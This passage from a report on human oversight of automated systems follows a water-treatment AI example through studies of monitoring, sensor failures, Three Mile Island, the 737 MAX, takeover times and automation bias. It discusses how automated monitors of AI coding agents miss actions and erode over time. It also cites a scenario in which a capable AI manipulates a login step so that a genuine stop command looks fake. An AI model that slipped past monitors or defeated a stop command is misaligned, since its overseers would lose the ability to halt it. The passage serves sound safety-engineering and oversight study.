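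The cost of human control mattered about as much. When its fixed cost rose from 0.75 to 1.25 times the baseline cost, the share of time the person was in control fell from 76% to 14%, and incidents rose from 5.05 to 6.20 per run. Of these, 4.8 per run come from a baseline incident rate that no checking can reduce, so the incidents that supervision could have prevented rose from about 0.25 to 1.4 per run, although the AI was as error-prone as before. A regime that is optimal in this sense reflects the owner's budget as well as the danger, so being optimal is not evidence that the risk is low.

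Yan and colleagues built the benefits of checking into the simulator, and they assume that the supervisor learns of each incident at once. Their controller sets a switching rate, ν, rather than an exact moment, so the chance that control has changed hands after a time *h* is 1 − e^(−ν*h*). Even at the highest rate they allow, 4 per unit of time in a run lasting 8 units, there is a 37% chance that control has not switched after a quarter of a unit. They say that this is not an emergency stop and that critical incidents may need an immediate override.

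The water works could use such a rule to decide who runs routine dosing for the next few hours. Three corrected doses in one shift might put the operator in charge, and a day without incidents might return dosing to the system. The manual switch would have to stay outside the rule, as would any fault that leaves no recorded incident, such as a broken analyzer that makes every dose look right.

### People and automated monitors

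Few operators can watch everything, so software often selects what they see. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs from public documents how an AI company might monitor its own coding agents. In this reconstruction, software flags suspicious sessions, filters and summarizes them, and people examine a minority in depth.

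This arrangement is weak because the person can't judge actions that the filter doesn't flag. If the filter flags a share *q* of the bad actions and the person stops a share *d* of those, together they stop *q* × *d* of the bad actions. With *q* at 0.8 and *d* at 0.9, that is 72%. Training the person to stop every flagged bad action would raise this only to 80%, and any further improvement has to come from the filter. For the 20% that the filter misses, a person who relies on it is out of the loop in practice, even with a working stop button.

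Automated filters can be much better than people at catching dangerous commands. Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command each among ordinary requests for approval. The testers rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the company's automated check blocked 89%. The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers rejected only 6 that the check let through. If both had reviewed every command and the testers had behaved the same way, together they would have stopped 89.6%, barely more than the check alone. The testers weren't working on their own projects, where they might have taken more care. The developer Simon Willison accepts that the check is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still misses 11%. Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

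Shared monitoring can also get worse without any part breaking. Carlucci and colleagues describe how people may remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, let exceptions accumulate, and keep the same number of reviewers as the work grows. Each change is reasonable, but all of them respond to the same pressures and reduce the margin of safety. A new AI model can reduce that margin immediately, because the monitors were tuned to the old one. Feedback may arrive too late to matter when monitoring happens after a session ends. Reviewers who read the AI's explanation alongside its work may end up checking whether the two match, which is easier than checking whether the work is right.

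Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data and don't claim to have shown that these things happen. They want companies to track measures such as monitoring coverage and the delay between an alert and an intervention. The water works could also have its operator check a random sample of the doses the filter did not flag, to find out what the filter misses.

### Judgment formed through the machine

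An operator can see every dose without having an independent view of it. Baum and Laux distinguish complementary intelligence, in which person and machine each form their own judgment, from hybrid intelligence, in which the person's judgment depends on the machine's representations. Their test is whether the person could, in principle, have reached the same judgment by independent means.

This distinction applies both in the loop and on the loop. A judge who weighs a computer's risk score alongside the law and the facts of the case is in the loop, and the judge's thinking remains separate from the machine's processing. A surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only through an augmented-reality display is also in the loop, but couldn't form the same judgment without the display. A warehouse operator on the loop may use their own knowledge of logistics to decide when to stop a fleet of robots. An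 intensive care doctor on the loop who has long worked with an early-warning system may have absorbed its way of assessing risk, and so still use it when overriding an alert.

Baum and Laux regard the doctor's position as precarious because effective oversight needs some independence from the system being overseen. They accept that hybrid intelligence is a matter of degree and leave open how to measure it. Hybrid intelligence can also help, since the surgeon sees more with the display than without it. The loss of independence matters when the person's job is to catch the machine's mistakes.

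At the water works, an operator who tests a sample by hand has a much more independent view than one who judges a chlorine reading by whether it matches the AI system's forecast, although both have the same manual switch and the same regime. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training staff to check AI outputs against alternative sensors, including their own senses, and to keep up their manual skills.

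### The supervision profile of the dosing system

A supervision profile has one row for each function, or more if the function's regime changes with the time of day. Suppose that during the day, the water works' AI system needs approval to raise the dose by more than 10%, and an unanswered request expires without changing the dose. It makes smaller increases and all cuts by default. At night nobody is at the desk, and every change takes effect by default. An alarm filter calls an operator at home, who needs 45 minutes to reach the plant. Treated water still takes four hours to pass through the storage tank, so the alarm has to reach the operator within three hours and 15 minutes.

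| Function | Regime | Who can stop it | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the flow meter and analyzer | Out of the loop | Nobody during operation | No opportunity |
| Raising the dose by more than 10%, day | In the loop | Operator, by withholding approval | Before the pump changes |
| Smaller increases and all cuts, day | On the loop | Operator, by taking manual control or closing the tank outlet | Before the water leaves the tank, within 4 hours |
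| Changing the dose at night, flagged | On the loop | On-call operator, by closing the tank outlet | Within 4 hours, including 45 minutes of travel |
| Changing the dose at night, not flagged | Out of the loop in practice | Nobody until the morning shift | Too late if the water has left the tank |
| Limiting the pump to 300 grams an hour | On the loop, anticipatory | Manager, by setting the cap | Before operation |

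The operator can see the sensor readings on the screen but has no second measurement to compare them with, so nobody appears in that row. The profile also needs a date and an owner, because the night rows change if someone raises the alarm threshold or cancels the on-call rota, even though the AI system's software stays the same.

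## Does supervision have to reach the sensors and physical controls?

In the water works' supervision profile, nobody can stop a bad reading from the flow meter or the analyzer, and every other row depends on those readings. If the analyzer is broken and the screen shows too little chlorine, an operator who approves a higher dose has done the job correctly, even if the water already contains twice the target amount.

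In many physical systems that companies call "supervised", a person only accepts or rejects what the system proposes on a screen. People tend to assume the label means that someone can also check what the system senses and stop what it moves. Approval on a screen is closer to sufficient for a system that drafts letters, because the person who approves a letter reads the same text as its recipient. At the water works, the operator approves a number, which doesn't let them check the water the town drinks.

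Supervision has to reach any sensor or actuator where harm can start. It requires a check that would reveal a fault in time and a way to stop the physical effect, but a person doesn't have to watch the device.

### Sensing, deciding and intervening

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Achieving them takes a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, and a failure in any of the three can mean a loss of control. An operator who only approves decisions supervises only the decision-making. Sensing can still fail outright or be distorted, too coarse or out of date, and intervention can break down, come at the wrong time or act in the wrong place.

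Chin and colleagues add that a loop can also act on other systems. At the water works, for example, the AI system's loop controls the chlorine, and the operator's loop controls the AI system. The operator's loop needs its own means of intervening and its own sensor, not just the analyzer that the AI system uses.

Safety engineers have a more detailed version of this idea. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within its safety constraints. Its hazard analysis, STPA, starts from the loss and works backward. Analysts draw the control structure and list the control actions that would be unsafe. An action can be unsafe because the controller omits it when necessary, takes it when harmful, times it wrongly, or continues it for too long or stops it too soon. The analysts then look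 for everything that could cause each unsafe action.

In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) tell analysts to describe an unsafe action by the actual state of the world, not by what the controller might believe about it. At the water works, the unsafe action is "raising the dose when the water already holds too much chlorine". If the analyst instead wrote "when the analyzer shows too much chlorine", the analysis would miss every overdose that a faulty analyzer causes.

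Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, applied STPA to systems that contain AI. They modeled four components: a human controller, an actuator, a controlled process with an AI inside it, and a sensor. They left out AI controllers and hybrid human-AI controllers, so using their tables for the water works requires adding the AI system's own loop beneath the operator's. They didn't compare STPA with other methods, and they acknowledge that no hazard analysis is guaranteed to find every hazard.

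### The loop, link by link

The loop at the waterworks has six links. The analyzer responds to the chlorine in the water, software turns its signal into a reading, the AI system chooses a dose, a command goes to the pump, the pump injects chlorine, and the chlorine level in the water changes.

*Raw sensor.* The supervisor needs some evidence about the chlorine that doesn't come from this analyzer. Sensors fail, lose power and lose accuracy with age. A correct reading can also mislead. In an example from Leveson and Thomas, the wheels of a braking aircraft lock, and the wheel sensors correctly show zero speed while the aircraft is still moving. Similarly, if an analyzer is on a side pipe that clogs, it would keep measuring the water trapped there. If supervision leaves out this link, both the AI system and the operator can make decisions that fit the reading but are wrong for the water in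 the main pipe.

Software processes a reading before the supervisor sees it, by averaging the signal, converting its units and filling gaps. The supervisor also needs to see the raw signal and how old it is. Otherwise, if a cable is cut, the screen may keep showing the last value and the water can look steady. Unit conversion can also introduce errors. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because the code in one ground software file did not use metric units.

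*Decision* is the link that approvals and vetoes cover. The supervisor needs to see the proposed dose and the evidence for it, and to be able to refuse it. If nobody supervises this link, the AI system can choose a bad dose even when the data are good.

An approved command can reach the pump late, out of order or not at all, and the pump may receive conflicting commands from another controller. The supervisor needs to see the command that the pump received, which may differ from the one on the approval screen.

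An actuator such as a pump can jam, run too fast or start without a command. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft whose brakes come on during takeoff because a hydraulic valve has failed, although the brake controller sent no command. An approval step doesn't protect against this because nobody proposed the action. The supervisor needs to see what the pump is delivering and be able to stop it directly.

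Finally, someone or something has to measure the physical state of the treated water and be able to keep it from leaving. Leveson and Thomas describe a common design flaw in which a controller acts as if its earlier commands took effect, especially when it gets no feedback on whether they did. People also assume this when a control panel shows them only the command and not its result.

### Three Mile Island

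On March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to let steam out, as it should have. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

According to the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, the official US investigation, the control room light for this valve showed only that a signal to close it had been sent. The operators relied on the light and believed the valve had closed. Their supervision therefore did not cover the valve's physical state after the command. They could still have intervened at any time, because a backup valve on the same line could stop the leak, and eventually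 did.

The plant had installed the light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier. Somebody had correctly identified the dangerous valve but connected the light one step before it in the control chain.

The operators had an independent clue that the valve was open. Temperatures in the drain pipe below it reached 285°F, and one of the plant's procedures treated 200°F as a sign of an open valve. But a slight leak had kept the pipe near 200°F for some time, so the crew were used to high readings and explained away the higher ones. A second sensor is a useful check only if its normal reading differs from its reading during a fault.

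The operators also misinterpreted a correct instrument reading. Steam bubbles in the reactor pushed water up into the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling system, and the operators took its rising level to mean that the system had plenty of water. So they cut the flow from the emergency pumps, which had started automatically, from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The Kemeny Commission found that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the pumps alone.

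In this case the automatic system was working correctly and its human supervisors stopped it. The formula for a supervised system, *f* × (1 − *c*), leaves out such accidents because in it a supervisor can at worst fail to help. In practice, people who can move the actuators without knowing the physical state can turn a minor fault into a serious accident.

Besides the light, the Commission blamed poor training, inadequate procedures and a badly designed control room, where more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident. In September 1977 the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, which was running at only 9% power. Operators there shut the backup valve after about 20 minutes, and there were no serious consequences. The plant's designer and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) both investigated, but neither told other plants what their operators should do.

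### The Boeing 737 MAX

At Three Mile Island the gap was at the end of the loop. On the Boeing 737 MAX it was at the start.

MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, was software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when its angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) became too large. On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The final report by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, published a year later, listed 89 findings but no single cause (Bellamy, Aviation Today, 2019). One contributing factor, quoted in Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), was the design of MCAS, which relied on one angle-of-attack sensor. That sensor was misaligned on this flight, and the Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that MCAS responded to its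 false data by pushing the nose down.

The unsupervised link was the raw sensor. The aircraft carried two of them, but MCAS acted on one without comparing it with the other.

The pilots were on the loop, since they could counter MCAS and switch off the motor it used. Boeing initially defended the design on this ground, according to FlightGlobal, insisting that pilots could disable MCAS by following established procedures for a runaway stabilizer, the tail surface that MCAS moved. A person who can stop the actuator can in principle stop the harm whichever earlier link has failed, but only if they work out what is happening in time, and Boeing's design made this harder than it needed to be. The head of the Indonesian committee, quoted in FOX 13 Seattle's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*, said that neither the flight manual nor crew training included information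 about MCAS. In STPA terms, the pilots had an inadequate process model, because their understanding of the aircraft left out one of the systems controlling it.

A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, after MCAS again acted on false data from one sensor. Regulators grounded the aircraft, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cleared it to fly again in November 2020. The first three safety issues listed in the FAA's (2020) summary of its review are the reliance on a single sensor, a reset that made MCAS repeat its commands, and MCAS's trim authority, meaning how far it could move the tail. These correspond to the sensor, the command and the actuator, so the sensor was not the only weak point. An unchecked sensor would have mattered much less if MCAS had been able to move the tail only once and only slightly.

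The redesign covers all three. According to Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*, MCAS now shuts off if the two sensors disagree, and its total authority is limited. The comparison happens after the flight computers process the two values, so it also catches processing errors.

Shutting off is a good response for MCAS because the aircraft can fly without it. The water works can't simply shut off the chlorine when its analyzers disagree, so it would have to switch to the conventional controller described earlier.

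### Position feedback, second sensors and interlocks

The fix for the indicator light at Three Mile Island was to measure the valve's position. A summary of the accident by IChemE, the British-based institution of chemical engineers, lists the missing position indicator among the root causes and calls a "command to close" signal an inadequate proxy for the valve's position. After the accident, the NRC required nuclear plants to show the position of such valves in the control room.

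A sensor can also measure the effect of the valve's position. EPRI, the research institute of the US electric power industry, evaluated sensors that work like microphones on the outside of a valve or its piping. Steam rushing through an open valve is much louder than the background noise when the valve is tightly shut. Because the sensor responds to the leak itself, it would also detect steam escaping past a damaged seal while the valve's position switch reads "closed". For the chlorine pump, the equivalent would be a scale under the chlorine tank, since a falling weight shows that chlorine has left the tank, while pump speed shows only that the motor is turning.

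A second sensor helps only to the extent that it fails independently of the first. Suppose each of two analyzers is wrong 1% of the time. If their faults are unrelated, both are wrong at once 0.01% of the time. If a tenth of the faults have a shared cause, such as a bad batch of reagent or one technician who calibrates both incorrectly, both are wrong about 0.11% of the time, eleven times as often. Two analyzers of different types, on different pipes and with different maintenance schedules, are therefore better than two identical ones side by side. When two analyzers disagree, the operator still can't tell from their readings which one is wrong. A third analyzer allows a majority vote, or the operator can test a sample by hand.

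An interlock is a device that prevents an action unless some condition holds, without waiting for a decision from a controller or a person. In a reactor, for example, two motor-driven valves may separate the high-pressure cooling system from a subsystem built for lower pressure. NRC guidance recommends "independent and diverse" interlocks to keep both valves from opening unless the pressure is low enough for the subsystem. "Diverse" means the two interlocks work in different ways, so that one design flaw doesn't defeat both.

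At the water works, a relay could cut power to the chlorine pump whenever a flow switch detects no water in the intake pipe. Another could close the outlet of the storage tank whenever a separate analyzer there measures more than 3 grams of chlorine per cubic meter. Engineers often wire these interlocks directly, without software, so that neither a bug nor a new version of the AI system can change the rule. Interlocks are a form of anticipatory supervision, and their sensors and actuators can fail too.

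The operator's manual switch also needs a path outside the AI system. If "manual" is a button on the AI system's own screen, it depends on the software the operator is trying to stop and fails when that software freezes. A switch that physically disconnects the AI system's signal from the pump works regardless. Barrett and colleagues consider the possibility that a more capable AI pursuing its own goals could manipulate the login procedure so that a genuine stop command looks like an impostor's. Nothing suggests that a dosing system would do this, but a switch in the pump's wiring would still work if it did.

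A company can also limit the actuator. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do in practice. The manager's cap of 300 grams an hour limits what the pump will do, and a software fault could remove it. To limit what the system can do, the company could install a pump too small to deliver more than 300 grams an hour. But a control system also needs enough capacity to cope with its surroundings, and a pump that small might not keep up when a storm washes contaminants into the river.

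### What ISO/IEC TS 8200 and TR 5469 ask for

Two 2024 documents from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC deal with parts of this problem. ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems, covers whether people or other outside agents can observe the system's state and change it. It also covers how control passes between the system and those agents, the cost of the transfer, how to handle uncertainty during it, and how to verify and validate all of this.

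This list works well for the manual switch, since it would prompt the water works to ask how long a handover takes and what the pump does in the meantime. But the observability requirement refers to the state of the AI system, and a company could read that narrowly enough to leave out the state of the water. The dosing software could accurately report its inputs, mode and chosen dose while the analyzer was wrong, so the company could meet the requirement and still be unable to detect the overdose.

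ISO/IEC TR 5469 is about functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. This technical report offers guidance and sets no requirements. It discusses AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, and AI used to design safety functions. The water works fits the second case if it uses the outlet interlock, a simple device without AI that guards against the AI system's mistakes. The report also describes architectures in which a supervising function keeps an AI component within safe limits, or a detector switches to a simpler backup.

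TR 5469 builds on IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, which counts the sensors, communication paths and actuators as parts of a safety-related system. An engineer working to that standard would consider a safety function incomplete if it covered only what happens on a screen. Anyone who calls an approval step a safety measure for the pump should probably have to meet the same standard and show how the operator would learn of a bad dose and what refusing approval would physically stop.

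### Nobody can inspect every sensor

A large plant may have thousands of instruments, and no operator could look at them all. Chin and colleagues argue that being in control can't mean actively controlling every component at all times. Shepherds control a flock without controlling each sheep, and a delivery company controls its trucks without steering them.

The objection is correct about watching, but an independent check on a reading is different from watching it, and often more useful. An operator could watch a drifting analyzer all night and see a steady number, while a colleague who spent five minutes a day testing a sample by hand would find the fault.

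How often to check depends on how fast a fault can cause harm. NRC (1986) guidance cites a requirement that someone observe valves with remote position indicators at least once every two years to confirm the indicators are accurate. That interval may be reasonable for a sturdy switch that other tests also cover, but it would be far too long for a chlorine analyzer that can go wrong in a week.

Safety devices need checks too, because a fault in an idle interlock stays hidden until the interlock is needed. If the outlet analyzer fails once every ten years on average and technicians test it once a year, a fault lasts about six months before anyone finds it, so the interlock is out of order about 5% of the time. Monthly tests would reduce this to about 0.4%.

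STPA also reduces the number of instruments that need this treatment. It works backward from a particular harm, so it lists only the sensors whose errors could contribute to that harm. For an overdose, these are the flow meter and the analyzer.

Testing also creates risk, because people who close a safety valve for a test may leave it closed. At Three Mile Island, closed valves kept backup water from reaching the steam generators for the first eight minutes. IChemE attributes this to a failure to reset a valve after a routine test a few days earlier, though other explanations remain possible and the delay had little effect on the outcome.

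Checks also lapse, as monitoring rules that never catch anything do, and Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits to detect this. Three Mile Island had a waiver for the required effectiveness tests on one set of iodine filters, and the plant's filters didn't perform as designed during the accident. If someone at the water works stops the daily hand test because it always agrees with the analyzer, supervision of that sensor ends, though nothing changes on the screen.

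### A drifting chlorine analyzer

Suppose the water works treats 50 cubic meters of water an hour. The chlorine target in the treated water is 1 gram per cubic meter, and contaminants use up another gram, so the right dose is 2 grams per cubic meter and the pump delivers 100 grams an hour. The water works counts 4 grams per cubic meter in the treated water as an overdose.

The analyzer starts to lose 5 percentage points of sensitivity a day. After *n* days it shows 1 − 0.05*n* of the true value. The AI system keeps the reading at 1 gram, so the true concentration is 1 / (1 − 0.05*n*).

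| Day | Analyzer reading (g/m³) | True chlorine (g/m³) | Dose (g/m³) | Pump (g/hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 100 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 117 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 150 |
| 15 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 250 |

The screen shows chlorine exactly on target for all fifteen days. The AI system raises the dose in many small steps, each well below the 10% that would need the operator's approval, and the pump stays below its cap of 300 grams an hour.

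Requiring approval for every step would make little difference. Each request would show a reading slightly below target, so a careful operator would approve it. An operator with a veto would have no reason to use it, and a manager who read the log the next morning would find nothing wrong with the chlorine readings. These forms of supervision give very different results when the AI system makes a bad decision, but they give nearly the same result here because the decisions are correct given the readings.

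One clue on the screen is that by day 10 the pump is delivering 150 grams of chlorine an hour instead of 100. An operator who knows the plant might ask why. But dirtier river water would also require more chlorine, so the operator would need a separate measurement to know whether that was the cause.

A hand test provides one. Suppose the rule is to investigate whenever the test and the analyzer differ by more than 20%. A daily test reveals the drift on day 4, when the true value is 1.25 grams. With less frequent tests, the worst case is that the drift starts just after a test. A weekly test would then find 1.5 grams on day 7, and a test every two weeks would find 3.3 grams on day 14, one day before the overdose. A monthly test could come after the overdose.

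The hand test is much weaker against a sudden fault. If the analyzer sticks at 0.8 grams, below the target, the AI system keeps raising the dose. With a 5% increase every five minutes, again too small to need approval, the treated water passes 4 grams after about an hour and a half. That water reaches the first homes four hours later. A daily test would probably miss this, but the interlock on the tank outlet would catch it as long as its own analyzer works, because it measures the water that is about to leave. It therefore also protects the homes from an overdose caused by a fault in the flow meter, the software, the command or the pump.

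Closing the outlet also cuts off the town's supply, so the operator still has to find the fault, switch the pump to the conventional controller and deal with the water in the tank. The interlock does nothing if the analyzer drifts the other way. The AI system would then add too little chlorine and the outlet would stay open, so the supervision profile needs a separate row for that harm, with its own low-chlorine alarm or hand test.

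## How well do people on the loop detect and stop failures?

An interlock on the tank outlet acts automatically, but most of the water works' other protections depend on the operator noticing a problem and acting in time. People do this fairly well when an alarm alerts them and they have time to check, but badly when a system rarely fails and they have to spot the failure for themselves. Measured detection rates vary too much between studies for any single figure to suit every system.

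### The time budget

A supervisor can prevent a harm only if the whole response takes less time than the harm does. The supervisor has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and send a command, and then the actuator has to move. If *H* is the time from the fault to the harm, the condition is

notice + understand + decide + command + actuator < *H*

At the water works, *H* is the four hours that treated water takes to pass through the storage tank. Suppose the AI system wrongly triples the dose while every instrument works, so the operator can see the error on the screen. The operator can protect the homes by closing the tank outlet.

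During the day, the operator looks at the screen every half hour, confirms a high reading with a hand test, and checks with the manager before cutting off the town's water. The large outlet valve takes four minutes to close. At night, the alarm filter calls the operator only when the two-hour average reading is too high. The operator sleeps through the first calls, answers after 40 minutes, and then drives to the plant. The manager is also asleep and takes longer to reach.

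| Step | Day (minutes) | Night (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 30 | 160 |
| Travel | 0 | 45 |
| Understand (hand test) | 15 | 15 |
| Decide | 5 | 20 |
| Send the command | 1 | 1 |
| Valve closes | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | **55** | **245** |
| Time to harm | 240 | 240 |

The day operator has three hours to spare, but the night operator closes the valve five minutes after the first overdosed water has left the tank, even though no single step took unreasonably long. The supervision profile allowed three hours and 15 minutes for the alarm to reach the operator because it included only the driving time. With the other steps included, the operator has to know of the problem within two hours and 35 minutes.

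The easiest way to save time is to have the alarm average over one hour, which would gain an hour but probably cause more false alarms. A remote control for the outlet would save the operator the drive, but they would then have to cut off a town's water from home without a hand test. *H* can also change. If the town draws water twice as fast on a hot day, the tank gives only two hours of protection, which is still enough for the day operator. If the analyzer is wrong, the operator may notice nothing until the next hand test, however fast the other steps are.

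### How quickly drivers take over

Researchers have measured this kind of response most often in automated cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants who had to take back control of a car. Takeover time was the time from a takeover request, or from the appearance of a hazard, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. It averaged 2.72 seconds across 520 experimental conditions, and the means for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

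The slowest result, 20 seconds, came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Drivers used some of that time, so the result doesn't show that people need 20 seconds. Drivers with a large time budget took 1.35 seconds longer on average than drivers with a small one. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast drivers can act from how fast they think they need to act. When they have time, drivers check their mirrors and adjust their seat.

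Drivers holding a phone or similar device took 1.33 seconds longer to take over. Drivers taking over for the second time were one second faster than the first time, which suggests that even one drill is worth having. Drivers responded 1.41 seconds faster to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual request, although few studies made that comparison. This favors alerting an on-call operator with a ringing phone rather than a message on a screen.

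These figures cover only part of the time budget. In 486 of the 520 conditions, the car asked the driver to take over, so the studies mostly measured how fast people respond to a request. A person on the loop often gets no request and has to notice the failure first. Almost all the studies also used driving simulators, where participants probably expected something to happen.

The average takeover time also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that takeover times are typically right-skewed, meaning a minority of drivers take much longer than the rest. If nine drivers each take 2 seconds and a tenth driver takes 9, the average is 2.7 seconds. With a limit of 4 seconds, one driver in ten would fail to take over in time, even though the limit is well above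 the average.

Giving people more time helps only up to a point. Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which outcomes improve once the time budget exceeds what a driver needs, then worsen if it is far too long. Drivers may mistake a very early request to take over for a false alarm and ignore it. Operators at the water works could likewise ignore an alarm that rings at the first slight rise in chlorine.

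Some real cars give drivers much too little time to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two cars in situations that their steering systems couldn't handle. One car's takeover request came an average of 0.56 seconds before the car left its lane, and the other's came 0.47 seconds before. Both times are shorter than the fastest mean takeover time that Zhang and colleagues found in any condition. Drivers of such cars have to watch the road continuously, because if they wait for the request they will usually be too late.

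### The Tempe crash

Uber relied on continuous watching in its road tests in Tempe, Arizona, where the fatal crash described earlier happened in March 2018. The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across the road in the evening. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

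| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down toward her phone |
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car comes out of a curve, and an attentive driver would have the pedestrian in view |
| 1.2 | The software recognizes that a collision is imminent and holds back braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
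| 0.2 | An alarm sounds |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel |

The operator therefore looked up shortly before the alarm, which the shorter account by Chiodo and colleagues doesn't mention. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to detect the pedestrian and start to respond, and would likely have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The average takeover time of 2.72 seconds falls inside that range. An operator who followed Uber's instructions, with hands hovering over the wheel and a foot above the brake, should have been faster than most drivers in the simulator studies, but might still not have reacted in time.

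She was streaming a video on her phone. During the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking toward the bottom of the center console, where the phone was. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. On her first pass along the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight without incident.

The car's software made a late rescue almost impossible, which left the operator's own attention as the only protection. The software lost its record of the pedestrian's movement each time it reclassified her, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had also programmed the one-second delay to keep false alarms from causing violent maneuvers, and the car didn't alert the operator when the delay began. An alert at that moment would have come 1.2 seconds before impact, less than half the average takeover time.

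Uber had removed other protections. Five months earlier, it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, and supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings from the cameras facing the operators. Uber had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking during tests to avoid possible radar interference. When Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing organization, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy, a standard Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

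The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators and its failure to deal with complacency as contributing factors. These findings are consistent, because the operator broke the rules and Uber had planned very little for that possibility.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that alerts the operator and reports to a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. It kept Volvo's emergency braking on and phased out the delay. The NTSB judged that the new supervision of operators begins to address the problem, but gave no figures on how many hazards operators caught before and after the changes.

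### Watching a system that rarely fails

The NTSB calls the employee's long distraction before the crash a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less closely because it usually works. Researchers have found this effect in simulated industrial plants, air traffic control and aircraft crashes. It is weaker when the task is simple and stronger when failures are rare, because people are then worse at detecting the ones that occur. Uber's test fleet had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times.

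A more reliable AI system can therefore come with a less reliable supervisor. In the earlier example, the system has one dangerous fault every two years and the operator stops nine in ten, so the town gets an overdose every twenty years. If engineers halve the number of faults but the operator stops only eight in ten, the overdose rate stays the same. If the operator stops only seven in ten, an overdose comes about every 13 years, and the improvement has made the town less safe. These figures are invented, and nobody has shown that reliability gains usually cancel out. But an engineer who improves the AI system can't assume that the operator will keep stopping the same share of faults.

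Besides struggling to stay attentive, people who move from doing a task to monitoring it lose practice and situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what is going on and what it implies. Engineers call the resulting drop in performance the "out-of-the-loop problem". In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an irony of automation that the more an automated system can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

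This loss of practice lengthens the steps in the time budget that come after the operator notices a failure. An operator who has not set a chlorine dose by hand for a year may see the alarm at once but still spend an hour working out which instrument is right. Regular shifts on manual control would maintain the skill, though some dosing would be less efficient.

### Following wrong advice

Even an alert person can show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024) reviews the research for CNIL, the French data protection authority.

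Of the experiments she describes, one by Jacobs and colleagues (2021) gives the clearest evidence about supervision, because it compares advised decisions with unaided ones and separates out the cases where the advice was wrong. Clinicians chose treatments for fictitious psychiatric patients, with or without a recommendation from a machine learning system. On average, the recommendations made almost no difference to the quality of the clinicians' choices, and they did worse than the system alone either way. When the system was wrong, as judged by a panel of psychiatrists, clinicians who saw its recommendation did worse than those who saw none.

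Another experiment suggests that the cause isn't a special respect for machines. Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave doctors diagnostic advice labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human, though humans had written all of it. The more expert doctors rated the "AI" advice lower, but their diagnoses still got better or worse with the quality of the advice, whatever its label. Barot takes this as a sign that people may follow advice simply because they see it before forming their own view. If so, telling operators to be more skeptical of the AI system won't do much, but having them run the hand test before they see its forecast might help.

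People can also trust a machine too little. In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), participants who had watched an algorithm make mistakes tended to prefer human forecasts, even when these had up to twice the algorithm's error rate. An operator who has driven to the plant for three false alarms could similarly distrust the fourth. Supervisors need to tell good outputs from bad ones, and trusting the machine more or less overall doesn't help them do that. Jacobs and colleagues found that clinicians who were more familiar with the machine learning system followed it less often, whether it was right or wrong.

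Barot also reports that people with very little time to decide tend to follow the algorithm. A supervisor with a tight time limit may therefore fail either by running out of time or by following the algorithm in order to finish in time.

### Approving the actions of AI agents

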